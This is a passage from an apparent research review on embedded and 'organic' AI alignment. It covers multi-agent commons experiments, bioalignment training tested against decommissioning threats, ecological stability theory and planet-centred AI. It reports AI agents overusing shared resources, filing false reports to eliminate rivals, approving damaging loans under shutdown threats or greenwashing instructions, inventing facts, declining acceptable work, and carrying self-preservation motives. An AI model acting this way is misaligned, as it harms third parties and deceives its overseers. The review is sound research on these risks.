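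The researchers then removed imitation, voting, or both. Across all runs in this comparison, groups lasted 21 rounds on average. Those with neither mechanism lasted 16 rounds, those with only imitation about 18, and those with only voting 27. Voting alone worked especially well for groups that began with selfish norms, which lasted 38 rounds. Imitation can hurt a commons because the agent that seems most worth copying at the moment may be taking too many fish.

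These figures matter for organic alignment because Softmax wants agents to learn their roles from one another. In this experiment, learning from others was a poor substitute for an explicit agreement. However, the agents adapted only through the information in their prompts, with no retraining between rounds, so a system whose training rewarded long-term survival might use imitation better.

### Draining a reserve they needed

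*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of dependence alone. Four copies of a model each ran an electricity supply with a surplus by day and a shortage by night. They could store energy privately, add some to a shared reserve, draw on the reserve, or reduce their own demand. Their instructions were to keep their own service running. They could not communicate or see what the others put in or took out.

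The reserve replenished itself much as a fish stock does. The researchers kept demand constant and varied how fast the reserve could regrow. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. All three preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum regrowth, and drained it when demand was 10 or 20 per cent greater.

Averaged across the three models, the agents in the 20 per cent case requested 21 per cent more than the maximum regrowth over the first 12 rounds. This was about as much as they needed, so on average they adjusted little to the shortage. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve had fallen below its most productive level. The agents that had emptied it had less energy later.

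The researchers also calculated what ideal users would do if each round's service were worth 95 per cent as much as the previous round's, so that service ten rounds ahead was worth about 60 per cent of service now. They found that even users who cared only about themselves would have preserved the reserve. The agents' dependence on the reserve therefore gave them enough reason to protect it, but they did not. Better foresight might have been enough for them to protect it. A way to talk and make agreements, which this experiment deliberately left out, might also have been enough.

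### Sanctions and their misuse

Communication does not always protect a commons. *AgentCity* describes a 2025 study in which Dante repeated Ostrom's laboratory experiment with language models. The agents achieved the maximum yield when they could make agreements and impose sanctions, but failed when they could only talk. People in such experiments usually benefit from talking alone, and so did GovSim's agents, so how much talking helps appears to depend on the model and the game.

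In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy outsider ignored social pressure and emptied a simulated fishery within two or three rounds. When the agents could vote to return an offender's catch to the lake at once, results improved by a factor of between 2.7 and 4.3 across four families of models. Restitution has an advantage in a fishery because it restores the stock as well as discouraging the offence, but few real harms are so easy to reverse.

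Agents can also use sanctions to attack one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulated settings. Agents competed for attention on social media in the first, competed for chatbot users in the second, and shared a fishery in the third. The researchers fine-tuned half of the agents on bad advice or insecure code, because such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. Under the simplest enforcement rule, a single report removed the accused agent.

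In the two competitive settings, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against their rivals, and the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. An agent that overfishes takes from everyone, so even a selfish neighbour gains by reporting it. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that interdependence can make self-interest benefit the group. But the effect was not reliable, since agents prompted to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery as well.

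Ye and Steinhardt then designed rules that were harder to abuse. Their best one scores each agent on how reliable it has been and penalises repeated false reports more and more heavily. It halved the rate at which good agents were removed without changing the rate for bad agents. The researchers found no single rule that was best everywhere.

Better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose each round between an institution with sanctions and one without, then decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Contributions fell, fluctuated or stagnated mainly among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas whether or not they used such reasoning. However, one-off dilemmas reward defection, so the *CoopEval* results don't predict how the same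 models will act under lasting rules.

### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents much more power over their institutions. Five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds and could propose laws written as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, fine or expel an agent, or move savings between agents. A checker tested each law, the agents voted, and the simulation enforced any law that won a majority.

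Each agent needed seven fish a round to stay in the game, so five needed 35. The first lake could supply 50 a round. The second shrank until it could supply only 32.5, and the group could get through only by saving its early surplus. The third shrank until it could supply 28, enough for exactly four agents. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs of each. The table shows the share of the 40 runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

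| Lake | Arrangement | Runs without starvation |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies 50 | No laws | 52.5% |
| Supplies 50 | Laws by majority vote | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 32.5 | No laws | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 32.5 | Laws by majority vote | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 28 | No laws | 0.0% |
| Shrinks to 28 | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Shrinks to 28 | Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Shrinks to 28 | One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% |
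| Shrinks to 28 | Majority vote, stocked treasury | 27.5% |

Self-government seemed to help only when fish were plentiful, and even that improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the smallest lake, extended reasoning and a treasury of 100 units, which the agents could vote to share out, raised survival equally, with 11 successes each. A run counted as a success even if the agents expelled someone. The agents expelled members in all 11 successes with extended reasoning, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with the treasury kept all five members.

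Agents often proposed expulsions but seldom approved them. Many proposals would also have expelled more agents than necessary. In the smallest lake, 118 proposed expulsion laws named their targets before the vote. Of these, 91 would have removed at least two agents, although removing one would have brought demand down to the final supply. Only one of the 91 passed.

To find out what drove the votes, Rehm changed when the expulsion in an old law would take effect. Agents approved the law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent the law would remove immediately, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who considered the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most of them had noticed it.

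A single sentence could also change how willing an agent was to sacrifice itself. In the smallest lake, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and an instruction to act in their own interest reduced it to 2.5 per cent. Softmax hopes to instil commitment to the whole through training, which might make it more durable, but these experiments did not involve training.

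The votes on removing others are more worrying for anyone who might belong to such a group. At least in this simulation, a procedural rule protected members better than concern for their lives did. Across all lakes, telling voters that removal required evidence of a violation and a prior warning lowered approval by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the expelled agent would not survive lowered it by 10.

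### Which of Ostrom's conditions did the agents meet?

Ostrom's eight conditions, as *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises them, provide a way to separate what the agents achieved from what the researchers arranged:

| Ostrom's condition | What the agents did | What the experimenters supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | Orchard agents drove rivals away; Rehm's agents rarely expelled a named member | The resource and the initial group |
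| Rules that suit local conditions | Stronger models agreed on sustainable catches when supplies were ample | The growth of the resource, usually with an explanation |
| Users help to change the rules | Proposed norms and laws and voted on them | The voting system and the kinds of law allowed |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Watched and reported one another | Records of catches and a way to report |
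| Penalties that fit the seriousness of the offence | Could write fines into laws | Ye and Steinhardt's escalating penalties |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Negotiated limits in conversation | Time to talk, but no court of appeal |
| Outside authorities accept self-government | Had no influence over this | Software that enforced valid laws |
| Several levels of organisation | Did not develop any | None |

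The agents acted most independently when they chose limits and wrote rules. Even there, "learning" refers to two different processes. The orchard agents learned to exclude rivals through rewards during the experiment. The language models had already learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about overfishing and fair shares, and then adapted to what they saw in the game. Their success shows that they can use familiar institutions under good conditions, but it does not show that depending on a group taught them to value the group.

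The researchers supplied most of the enforcement. Agents in Rehm's fishery could not ignore a law once it had passed, and GovSim's agents could not hide their catches. Real AI systems from competing companies might ignore rules and hide what they take. People in Ostrom's communities had to pay for monitoring and find someone willing to do it. Gupta and colleagues included some of that burden by making agents give up resources to punish others, and in their simpler simulations with rule-following agents, cooperation declined quickly after they switched punishment off.

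None of these experiments included several levels of organisation, the condition closest to Softmax's plan to build larger agents out of smaller ones. A test of this would need several groups that each manage their own resource and also share a larger one, so that a group could prosper by harming its neighbours. It would also need to include people. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues suggested adding human players to GovSim, but the tests described here still used only AI agents, so they can't show whether a group would vote differently if the member it could do without were a person.

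## Teaching a language model that it depends on living systems

Agents in the energy experiment drained a reserve they needed, so depending on something does not by itself make a language model protect it. Northen and Wang try to teach models this connection by training them on documented cases of such dependence. They then test whether the models still refuse to destroy an ecosystem when an operator threatens to shut them down. The models' decisions often improved a great deal, but it is much less clear that this was because the models had learned that they depend on anything.

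### Three claims

The training text supports three claims. The first is that people and the biosphere depend on each other. Crops need pollinators, for example, and the state of a fishery depends on how people fish it.

The second claim is that irreversible destruction removes options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that draining a wetland earns $12 million now or $10 million in a year. There is a 10 per cent chance that the wetland contains a compound worth $100 million, and a survey will find out within the year. An owner who must choose today between draining the wetland and keeping it for good compares $12 million with an expected $10 million, and drains it. An owner who waits for the survey can keep the wetland if it contains the compound and drain it otherwise, which is worth an expected 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = $19 million. Draining at once therefore gives up an expected $7 million,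 even though the survey will probably find nothing.

The third claim is that an AI system's capability depends on people and the biosphere. Living systems have inspired new materials, energy technologies and algorithms, so an AI system with almost any aim has a reason to preserve them.

This third claim was the first to be made. Northen and Wang argued in *Bioalignment* (March 2026) that a model would be less likely to preserve living systems if it treated them as something computers can fully simulate. In his post *a plan b for ai safety*, Northen asks why a powerful AI that people could no longer control would leave living systems alone. He answers that they might help it solve future problems, whatever its objective. He regards teaching models this as a safeguard that takes little effort, in case control fails. Critics worried that teaching models the value of biodiversity could lead the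 models to put nature above people, which is one reason the later work includes human welfare.

### From research papers to training text

To build the training text, Northen and Wang searched scientific databases for papers. One language model, gpt-oss-120b, checked whether each case was relevant and supported the claims, and 2,653 passed. Another, Claude Sonnet 5, rewrote 934 of them as short texts about a decision. Of these, 356 are about people's effects on ecosystems, 265 about lost options, and 313 about what living systems provide. Each text has a record linking it to its source.

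Northen and Wang left out anything about what AI does for people or nature, because they would have had to invent it. They also removed material that presented human absence or hardship as a good outcome.

They then used continued pretraining, in which an already trained model learns to predict more plain text, without rewards or examples of correct decisions. The training text totaled about 12 million tokens (words or parts of words), including general text that helps a model keep its existing knowledge. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights. Each run took hours on one to four graphics processors.

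Some of the main results come from an earlier, 557-document version of the corpus. According to *Beyond the greenwash*, that version combined 198 adapted World Bank project evaluations with other texts, some of them generated by a language model. The assurance that every document has a real source therefore does not apply to those results.

### Raising the pressure

The tests raise the pressure on a model in six steps. The model first receives a neutral request, then a performance target, then an instruction to treat one number as its only measure of success, then a threat of decommissioning, and then an instruction to ignore side effects. The sixth step applies the strongest pressure.

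In the forced-choice test, the model picks from a list of options. At each step, 22 of the 40 scenarios include an option that does irreversible harm, and choosing it counts as a failure. In the allocation test, the model divides a quota between a harmful source and a harmless one, with no list to choose from. The five allocation scenarios cover gold, timber, water, food and hungry children. The model answers each one ten times at each step, for a total of 300 decisions.

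| Model | Harmful allocations, before and after training | Average forced-choice failures | Forced-choice failures at the highest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 → 0 | 55% → 24% | 100% → 64% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 105 → 3 | 55% → 6% | 95% → 23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 → 0 | 21% → 5% | 64% → 45% |
| Qwen3-30B | 109 → 85 | 25% → 0.5% | 77% → 5% |
| Phi-4 | 52 → 6 | 42% → 37% | 100% → 100% |

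The averages give the first and last steps half weight. Northen and Wang advise against comparing the models with each other, because their technical set-ups differed.

The two tests often give different results for how well the training worked. Llama stopped making harmful allocations, yet at each of the two highest pressures it still failed 14 of the 22 forced-choice scenarios, down from all 22. Phi-4 improved greatly at allocation, but its forced-choice failures at those pressures did not change. Qwen3-30B showed the opposite pattern. A developer who ran only one of the tests could badly misjudge how a model would behave when the same decision was presented in another form.

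The 300 allocations also provide less evidence than 300 independent decisions would. In a related test, repeated answers agreed completely in 130 of 162 situations, so asking ten times usually produces the same answer each time. Llama made 30 of its 70 harmful decisions at the fifth step and 40 at the sixth, as it would if it always failed three of the five scenarios at the fifth step and four at the sixth. In that case, the improvement is closer to 7 situations out of 30.

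The scenario with hungry children tests whether training makes a model sacrifice people to protect nature. The only way to feed the children that night is to take the full quota from a source whose use harms the ecosystem. The trained models took the full quota at every level of pressure, as the untrained ones had. This result is reassuring, but it comes from a single scenario with an obvious right answer.

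### Was it the ecological content?

Any extra training on careful prose might make a model decide more carefully. To test for this, Northen and Wang wrote a control corpus with the same number of documents and a similar style, length and pattern of reasoning. Its documents are about weighing harm to machinery and capital, and they don't mention living systems.

They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on each corpus and gave it 40 ecological scenarios framed to encourage a harmful choice. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model found an option good for people, nature and the AI system alike. The model scored 0.550 (22 scenarios) when trained on neither corpus, 0.825 (33) when trained on the ecological corpus, and 0.425 (17) when trained on the neutral corpus.

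The gap of 16 scenarios between the two corpora is good evidence that a corpus's content matters. The evidence that the neutral corpus did harm is weaker, since it rests on five scenarios and one run. Northen and Wang did not repeat the control on any of the five larger models.

### Loans for harmful projects

Companies already use language models to summarise documents and write sustainability reports, as *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) describes. Northen and Wang's most realistic test resembles this work. Qwen3.6-27B plays a risk analyst who must approve, conditionally approve or decline a development proposal, then explain the decision in a memo. Of the 47 proposals, 27 are poor because they would cause serious, lasting ecological damage for a modest gain, but their text never names the damage. For example, one fishing company wants to use heavier gear on a rocky bank where its test nets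 brought up broken orange and white "bushes", which are deep-sea corals.

Under pressure, the model learns that its only measure of success is the volume of loans it approves this quarter, and that missing the target means decommissioning. In another version, it also receives an instruction to express concern for nature while deciding purely on short-term results. The table shows the share of poor proposals each model declined:

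| Situation | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 99% | 74% |
| Threat of decommissioning | 16% | 72% |
| Strongest pressure | 35% | 70% |
| Threat and instruction to greenwash | 4% | 53% |

The training changed how the model responded to pressure but did not make it stricter in general. Without pressure, it declined fewer poor proposals than the untrained model, though it attached conditions to almost all the rest. Pressure barely affected its decisions until the greenwashing instruction was added. The untrained model also recognised the corals. In its memo, it called them fragile and often protected, then dismissed them as irrelevant to the quarterly target. It cited the target or the threat in 101 of its 121 approvals under pressure, compared with 9 of 47 for the trained model.

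Part of the improvement is better lending. Under the threat, the trained model declined 80 per cent of the proposals whose damage would also cost the lender money, compared with 16 per cent for the untrained model. Where the lender stood to lose nothing, the trained model declined 61 per cent and the untrained model 17 per cent, so protecting the lender's money does not explain the whole difference.

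Northen and Wang had no neutral control for this model, so the loan test cannot rule out that any continued pretraining would have weakened the model's response to pressure from an operator.

### What the training costs

The trained model invented facts more often than the untrained one. Language models acting as judges found made-up details, such as species names or past incidents, in about a quarter of the trained model's answers, compared with a sixth of the untrained model's. The coral memo recommends a $150,000 loan for a different kind of net, a figure that is not in the proposal. It also leaves out the proposal's own alternative, a nearby muddy area that yields about 85 per cent of the bank's catch.

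After training, the judges flagged excessive caution in one in ten answers on acceptable proposals, up from one in thirty before. Under the threat, the trained model declined 20 per cent of the acceptable proposals, while the untrained model declined none.

Training did not measurably reduce general knowledge, but the check had only 50 questions and could miss a drop of several percentage points. Each training result comes from a single run. Northen and Wang built the corpus and the tests themselves. They keep most of the scenarios private so that future models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scenarios are fair. Domain experts did not review the loan proposals.

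### More training, less robustness

*Beyond the greenwash* compares three versions of Qwen3-30B that received increasingly heavy training on the earlier corpus. The lightest training was plain continued pretraining. The middle version's training emphasized words that mattered for the decision and added stories of recovery after harm. The heaviest training did the same with a larger set of added weights.

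The lightest version failed least often, averaging 0.4 per cent across the six levels of pressure. The middle version failed 2.7 per cent of the time, the heaviest 8.6 per cent and the untrained model 25 per cent. The ranking stayed the same when the models could reason before choosing and when they received the greenwashing instruction. Northen and Wang speculate that heavy training makes a model fragile and less able to reason.

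The finding needs replication. Updating the software library that ran the untrained model was enough to lower its average failure rate from 25.0 to 19.6 per cent, a shift of 5.4 points, or two thirds of the gap between the lightest and heaviest versions. All three versions ran on the same software, so software differences don't explain that gap, but each result still comes from a single run.

The test is also becoming less useful for the strongest models, because Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had no failures on it even without this training. They may not need the training, or the scenarios may not be hard enough to show when they would give in. Northen and Wang warn that scenarios written by AI could favour models from the same family as the one that wrote them, and they used Claude models throughout the project.

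### From a constraint to a fact

Northen and Wang consider the third claim critical. Developers usually try to protect nature by training a model to say that ecosystems matter. This amounts to an external constraint, which an operator can push against. If the model instead believes that its own capability depends on living systems, protecting them follows from its beliefs about the world, and an operator's instructions can't make those beliefs false.

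But a fact gives an agent a reason to act only if it bears on the agent's goals. A system whose only goal concerns this quarter's loans can accept all three claims and still approve the trawler. The corpus also reflects value judgments. Of its 934 texts, 780 support the claims and 78 contradict them, and Northen and Wang chose which outcomes the texts could present as good.

The training only teaches the model to predict text about dependence. It does not change what the model depends on. Its servers need the same electricity and repairs as before, so the model is no more embedded, in the sense of being dependent, than it was.

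No published test examines the third claim on its own. The neutral corpus left out all the ecological content, so the comparison can't show which part of that content caused the improvement. The neutral corpus kept a similar share of documents, about 12 per cent, in which an AI agent discusses its own interest in the first person. Talk of self-interest alone therefore did not produce the improvement, but combining it with ecology might have.

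The March paper came closest to measuring whether models believe the third claim. Ten models were asked to estimate how likely various biological and synthetic approaches to engineering problems were to succeed. Training on all or part of a collection of 6,636 biology papers shifted two small models' estimates in favour of the biological approaches. Northen and Wang later abandoned this measure because they had never shown that it predicted behaviour, and for Phi-4 it indicated the wrong direction. The companion paper includes 64 scenarios in which the interests of people, nature and AI conflict. It reports overall failure rates for only two of the trained versions, and leaves the analysis of which interest the models sacrificed to later work.

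The loan test gives some reason to doubt that self-interest drives the trained model's refusals. Suppose a model's only goal is to preserve its own future capability. It expects losing one coral bank to reduce that capability by a hundred-thousandth, and decommissioning to eliminate it. It should then approve the loan whenever it estimates that refusing raises the chance of decommissioning by more than one in 100,000. If it expected all its copies to make the same decision, it would have to weigh the loss of many reefs against many shutdowns. The trained model usually refused, and its coral memo cited the borrower's falling catch and the lender's legal risks but did not mention its own need for corals.

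A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on the whole corpus and another on a version that omits the third claim but matches the original in length and style. If both copies resisted pressure equally well, the third claim's appeal to the model's own capability would be unnecessary.

### If the dependence ends, or the model doubts it

If a model protects a living system because it is useful, its reason for doing so weakens as the system becomes less useful. In the wetland example, waiting is better than draining only while the chance of finding a valuable compound exceeds about 2.2 per cent. If a model came to believe that it could design such compounds without the wetland, and put the chance of finding anything new at 1 per cent, it would decide by the same reasoning to drain the land.

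Basecamp Research, a company that trains AI models on DNA, plans to collect genomes from more than 100 million species, according to R&D World's *Basecamp partners with Anthropic, NVIDIA for genomic database*. Its co-founder says the company is doing this because today's biological models have been trained on only a narrow slice of life. This supports the claim that some AI systems need living nature, at least for now. However, they need it as a source of data, and once a company has sequenced a species, it can keep using that data even if the species goes extinct.

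In *A new form of life has just been designed in a lab*, Woolfson argues that evolution now has a competitor. He cites the September 2025 announcement by Brian Hie, Samuel King and their colleagues at the Arc Institute that they had used AI to design a rudimentary form of life. A model that took his argument seriously might conclude that it needed wild species less. It could also reply that Basecamp's design models learned from the DNA of over a million newly identified species, and that a genome records little about how organisms live together.

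Northen's case depends on how little anyone understands about living systems. It is a good argument against irreversible destruction today, but it weakens as knowledge grows. It also favours keeping whatever might be informative, so a system that acted on this argument alone could store samples and maintain a few small reserves while letting the rest of an ecosystem disappear.

Northen and Wang accept that if some of the facts in the corpus are wrong, a model will make the opposite error and overprotect ecosystems that people could cheaply replace. They prefer this to a value that disappears under pressure without anyone noticing, because people can measure overprotection.

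A model might keep a trained habit after losing the belief that justified it. Nobody has reported testing this, for example by telling a trained model that scientists have a perfect simulation of the coral bank. If the model then approved the loan, its protection of the corals would depend on their claimed usefulness. If it still refused, something else would be causing the refusal, and the argument from dependence would explain less of its behaviour.

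### The appeal to the model's own continuation

The third claim is most persuasive to an agent that wants to remain capable. That desire also gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, retrained or replaced. Teaching a model to protect nature for the model's own benefit could therefore strengthen a motive that its developers don't want it to have.

The experiments show no sign that this happened. The trained model risked decommissioning more readily than the untrained one, and cited the threat less often when it approved a loan. But in the loan test, the model could escape the threat only by approving the loan. It could not deceive the operator about its decision, copy itself or block the shutdown, so the test is weak evidence of what a model with more power would do to keep itself running.

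Northen's post acknowledges the related danger that learning to value biology might make a powerful, misaligned AI more motivated to use and study living systems for its own ends. He thinks this would probably still be better than indifference. Whether it would be better for the organisms the AI studied, including any people, could depend heavily on what the studying involved.

### Kinship instead of usefulness

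*AI as a Child of Mother Earth* (Xu and Ge, 2024) proposes that technology express connection with nature, drawing on traditions that treat animals, plants and places as relatives. It tells a story about a robot named Fir, whose design commemorates an extinct tree. Fir calls herself a child of Mother Earth and has a hometown in the Pacific. When her human companion plans to thin out fire-prone plants in a forest, she asks how this will affect the forest in the long run.

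Fir's question is much like the one that Northen and Wang hope a trained model will raise, but the proposed reason for asking it is kinship, and a relative still has a claim to care when it stops being useful. A successful simulation of a coral bank would therefore not weaken the argument. The weakness is that someone has to make the machine treat the forest as kin, and Xu and Ge do not explain how to train this or how to distinguish it from pleasant talk. Warm words about nature would not be enough evidence, since the greenwashing instruction in the loan test also asked for them.

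Xu and Ge mainly hope to change people. They think commanding obedient devices at home reinforces the idea that nature exists to serve people, and that more reciprocal technology could weaken that idea. They suggest devices that involve the whole body and the senses, connect people with the wider ecosystem, and slow decisions enough for users to consider who else is affected. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unknown whether a few years with Fir would change how anyone treats a forest.

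They suggest that a cleaning robot could tell its owner about the materials, energy and labour that went into it, which would be easy to try. This would describe the machine's dependence on the Earth more directly than examples of algorithms inspired by ants. An honest account would probably include mines and power stations as well as forests, because a machine can depend on the Earth in ways that damage it.

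## Stability and correctability of embedded systems

Advocates of embedded design expect an AI system closely tied to its surroundings to look after those surroundings, but the same ties can spread faults. Ecologists have long studied this problem by asking whether ecosystems with more species and more links between them recover better from a disturbance. Their results apply only loosely to AI, but they show which kinds of connection make a network fragile. When a connected system goes wrong, safety depends on its correctability, meaning people's ability to change, restrict or remove it after deployment.

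### May's criterion

Before the 1970s, ecologists commonly believed that complexity made ecosystems stable, according to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026). They reasoned that if one species disappeared, the others in a large web would have many ways to adjust. In 1972 Robert May examined webs with random links and found that complexity made them unstable.

His model has S parts, such as species, which are in balance until something disturbs them slightly. A part on its own recovers at a rate of 1, so it loses half of any deviation in about 0.7 units of time. Each possible link between two parts exists with probability C. Its strength is a random number that is as likely to be positive as negative, and σ is the typical size of that number. The criterion follows in four steps:

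1. Each part receives about SC links.
2. Positive and negative effects partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. Its typical size is σ√(SC).
3. Any disturbance is a mixture of patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. In a large random network, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) outlines, these rates lie within a disk of radius σ√(SC). The links alone would therefore make the fastest pattern grow at about that rate.
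4. The parts' own recovery subtracts 1 from every rate, so all the patterns die out only if σ√(SC) is below 1.

With 100 parts, σ = 0.3 and a tenth of the possible links, σ√(SC) is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95. The network is stable, but the disturbance that fades most slowly takes about 13.5 units of time to shrink by half. With a fifth of the possible links, the value is 1.34 and a disturbance doubles about every two units of time. The stability boundary at 1 is slightly inexact for only 100 parts, so some networks at 0.95 would be unstable.

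May also pointed out that networks are more likely to be stable when their species are linked in separate groups. In earlier computer experiments, networks of 12 species with 15 per cent of the possible links were almost never stable. When the links ran only within three separate groups of four species, 35 per cent of the networks were stable.

### Links that steady and links that amplify

The links between species in real ecosystems are not random. A predator and its prey affect each other in opposite directions, since more prey means more predators and more predators means fewer prey. In mutualism, two species raise each other's numbers. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) found that predator–prey links stabilise a network, while mutualism and competition destabilise it.

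*Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) collects the criteria for each type of link. Applied to the same network of 100 parts, they give the following scores, and a network is stable if its score is below 1:

| Type of link | A tenth of possible links | A fifth of possible links |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Mixture of competition and mutualism | 1.55 | 2.20 |
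| Mutualism only | 2.37 | 4.74 |

Mutualism scores worst because its effects never cancel. If every part falls by one unit, each loses the support of about ten partners. This loss pulls it down at a rate of 2.37, while its own recovery pulls it up at a rate of only 1.

The mutual dependence that Softmax wants in organic alignment creates a problem, because it also spreads each member's losses to the others. Designers could compensate by making each member recover faster on its own, but that would also make the members less dependent on each other.

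In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, Thorne (2026) explains why opposed links do so little harm. He divides the effects between two parts into an exchange, which passes a disturbance back and forth, and an imbalance, which can amplify it. In his simplest test, only the imbalance can make the network unstable. Suppose one part pushes a second up with a strength of 5, and the second pushes the first down with the same strength. The pair swings back and forth but settles as quickly as two unconnected parts would. If each pushed the other up with that strength, the disturbance would grow at a rate of 4.

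In Bateson's steam engine example, the engine and its governor form an opposed pair, as do a program and an inspector who restricts it more tightly the further it strays. However, May's equations contain no delays, so they don't account for an inspector who reacts late, which can make the program's swings larger.

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, tested May's prediction that more complex ecosystems are less stable. They used models of 116 food webs that other researchers had fitted to field data. Stability was unrelated to the number of species, the share of possible links or the strength of the links. To find out why, the team altered the webs. Real webs have many weak links and a few strong ones. When the researchers used link strengths that followed a bell curve instead, more complex webs were less stable. Removing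 the opposition between predators' and prey's effects on each other had a similar but weaker result.

Allesina and Tang found that a large share of weak links makes a predator–prey network less likely to be stable. Jacquet and colleagues think they found a strong effect because their webs had between 6 and 54 species, while the theory describes very large networks. Their method covers only small disturbances, and they had no data on how strongly each species limits its own numbers.

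### How far the analogy extends to AI

Ecologists can only study food webs whose species have managed to coexist, since unstable combinations tend not to last. Companies can connect AI systems within weeks, with no comparable process to remove unstable combinations. Robert May's random network model may therefore be a better guide to a new network of AI systems than to the food web of an old lake.

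Researchers can't yet calculate whether a system of interacting AIs is stable. They would have to decide what counts as a part, then measure how strongly each part affects the others and how fast it recovers from a disturbance on its own. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) presents Agentology, a notation for drawing interacting AI systems, and acknowledges that the notation has a syntax but no semantics. An engineer can use it to map a network, but not to calculate the network's stability.

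The criterion also assumes that the system starts in balance, but companies keep adding AI systems and changing them. A stable system is not necessarily a good one, since retraining can settle on a model that has changed the people it predicts.

Shared models violate another of May's assumptions, that the effects are independent. *Identifying systemic risks and mitigation strategies of artificial intelligence in agriculture* lists uniform planting advice as a threat to crop diversity, though it does not measure the effect. Suppose 100 farms each use a different planting model, and each model independently has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the harvest each year. The chance that more than five farms fail in the same year is less than one in a thousand. If all the farms use the same model, the average loss is unchanged, but about once a century every farm fails at once. *Expert Assessment*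 (2025) warns that reliance on a few foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products, could spread environmental harm between previously separate ecosystems.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses the limits of the analysis. Thorne's work suggests another possible indicator, the rate at which a system recovers. An overseer could make a small, harmless change and measure how long the system takes to return to normal. In the 100-part network, recovery slows greatly as the number of links approaches the threshold, so increasing recovery times would be a reason to stop adding links.

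*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes monitoring the number of agents. It models a population of AI agents that gain resources through successful cyberattacks and lose members to defenders. If the agents don't collaborate, the population grows only when each agent is capable enough. If they do, the population grows once it exceeds a critical size, even if no individual agent becomes more capable.

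In an example with invented numbers, defenders shut down 10 per cent of the agents each week, while N agents working together add 0.001 × N² new ones. A population of 50 loses 5 and adds 2.5, so it dies out, while a population of 200 loses 20 and adds 40, so it grows. The critical size is 100, and a test with 50 agents would suggest that the population was harmless. The paper therefore recommends deploying larger populations gradually, while testers measure how capability changes with numbers. Its model is highly simplified, so it supports the general warning better than any particular threshold.

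### Planet-centred AI

An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still damage its surroundings. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, which concerns the operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes account of everyone the system affects. A recommender that increases engagement as its operator intended but also polarises its users is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Better engineering can't fix this when the operator and the public want different things, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws, markets and social norms.

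*Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) extends the concern to ecosystems and the climate. Its proposals are for "wicked" problems, in which people disagree about the aim and each intervention changes the problem. Before building a system, designers would map its surroundings and write down how its outputs should lead to the intended benefit. They would compare it with simpler methods and with using no AI. They would also decide in advance what damage would make them modify the system, roll it back or shut it down.

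Self-driving cars show why the boundary of the assessment matters. Pérez-Ortiz cites estimates that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21 per cent on average, and that easier travel would increase the distance households drive by between 2 and 47 per cent. If the saving applies to every kilometre, total operating emissions would fall by 19 per cent at the low estimate and rise by 16 per cent at the high one. They would stay the same if distance increased by about 27 per cent. A test of one car on a fixed route would not measure the change in distance.

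She also claims that, in wicked domains, AI systems built for efficiency or another narrow objective, without regard for feedback and long-term effects, are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. She considers this claim falsifiable. If planet-centred systems failed to reduce effects such as the extra driving, or to widen the limits within which the surrounding system can safely operate, she would count that as evidence against her approach.

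The paper reports no such test, and designing one would be difficult. Pérez-Ortiz describes wicked problems as having no reliable measure of success, so critics could reject whatever measure a tester chose. Comparing planet-centred systems only with conventional ones would also leave half the claim untested, because both might be better or worse than no AI. A fair trial would need three groups of similar cities, one with conventional self-driving cars, one with planet-centred ones and one with neither. It would also need an agreed measure, such as total transport emissions.

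Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI safety researchers mainly study whether systems pursue the intended objectives and remain under control, while even well-aligned systems can worsen a crisis when many people use them. This is her reply to safety researchers who might say that their field already covers catastrophic and long-term risks. She considers her approach and theirs complementary. The distinction is less sharp than she suggests, since Korinek and Balwit treat harm to third parties as part of alignment. Her proposals also depend on control, because an overseer who discovers that a system is draining a wetland still has to be able to stop it.

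### Enough water, and limits on energy

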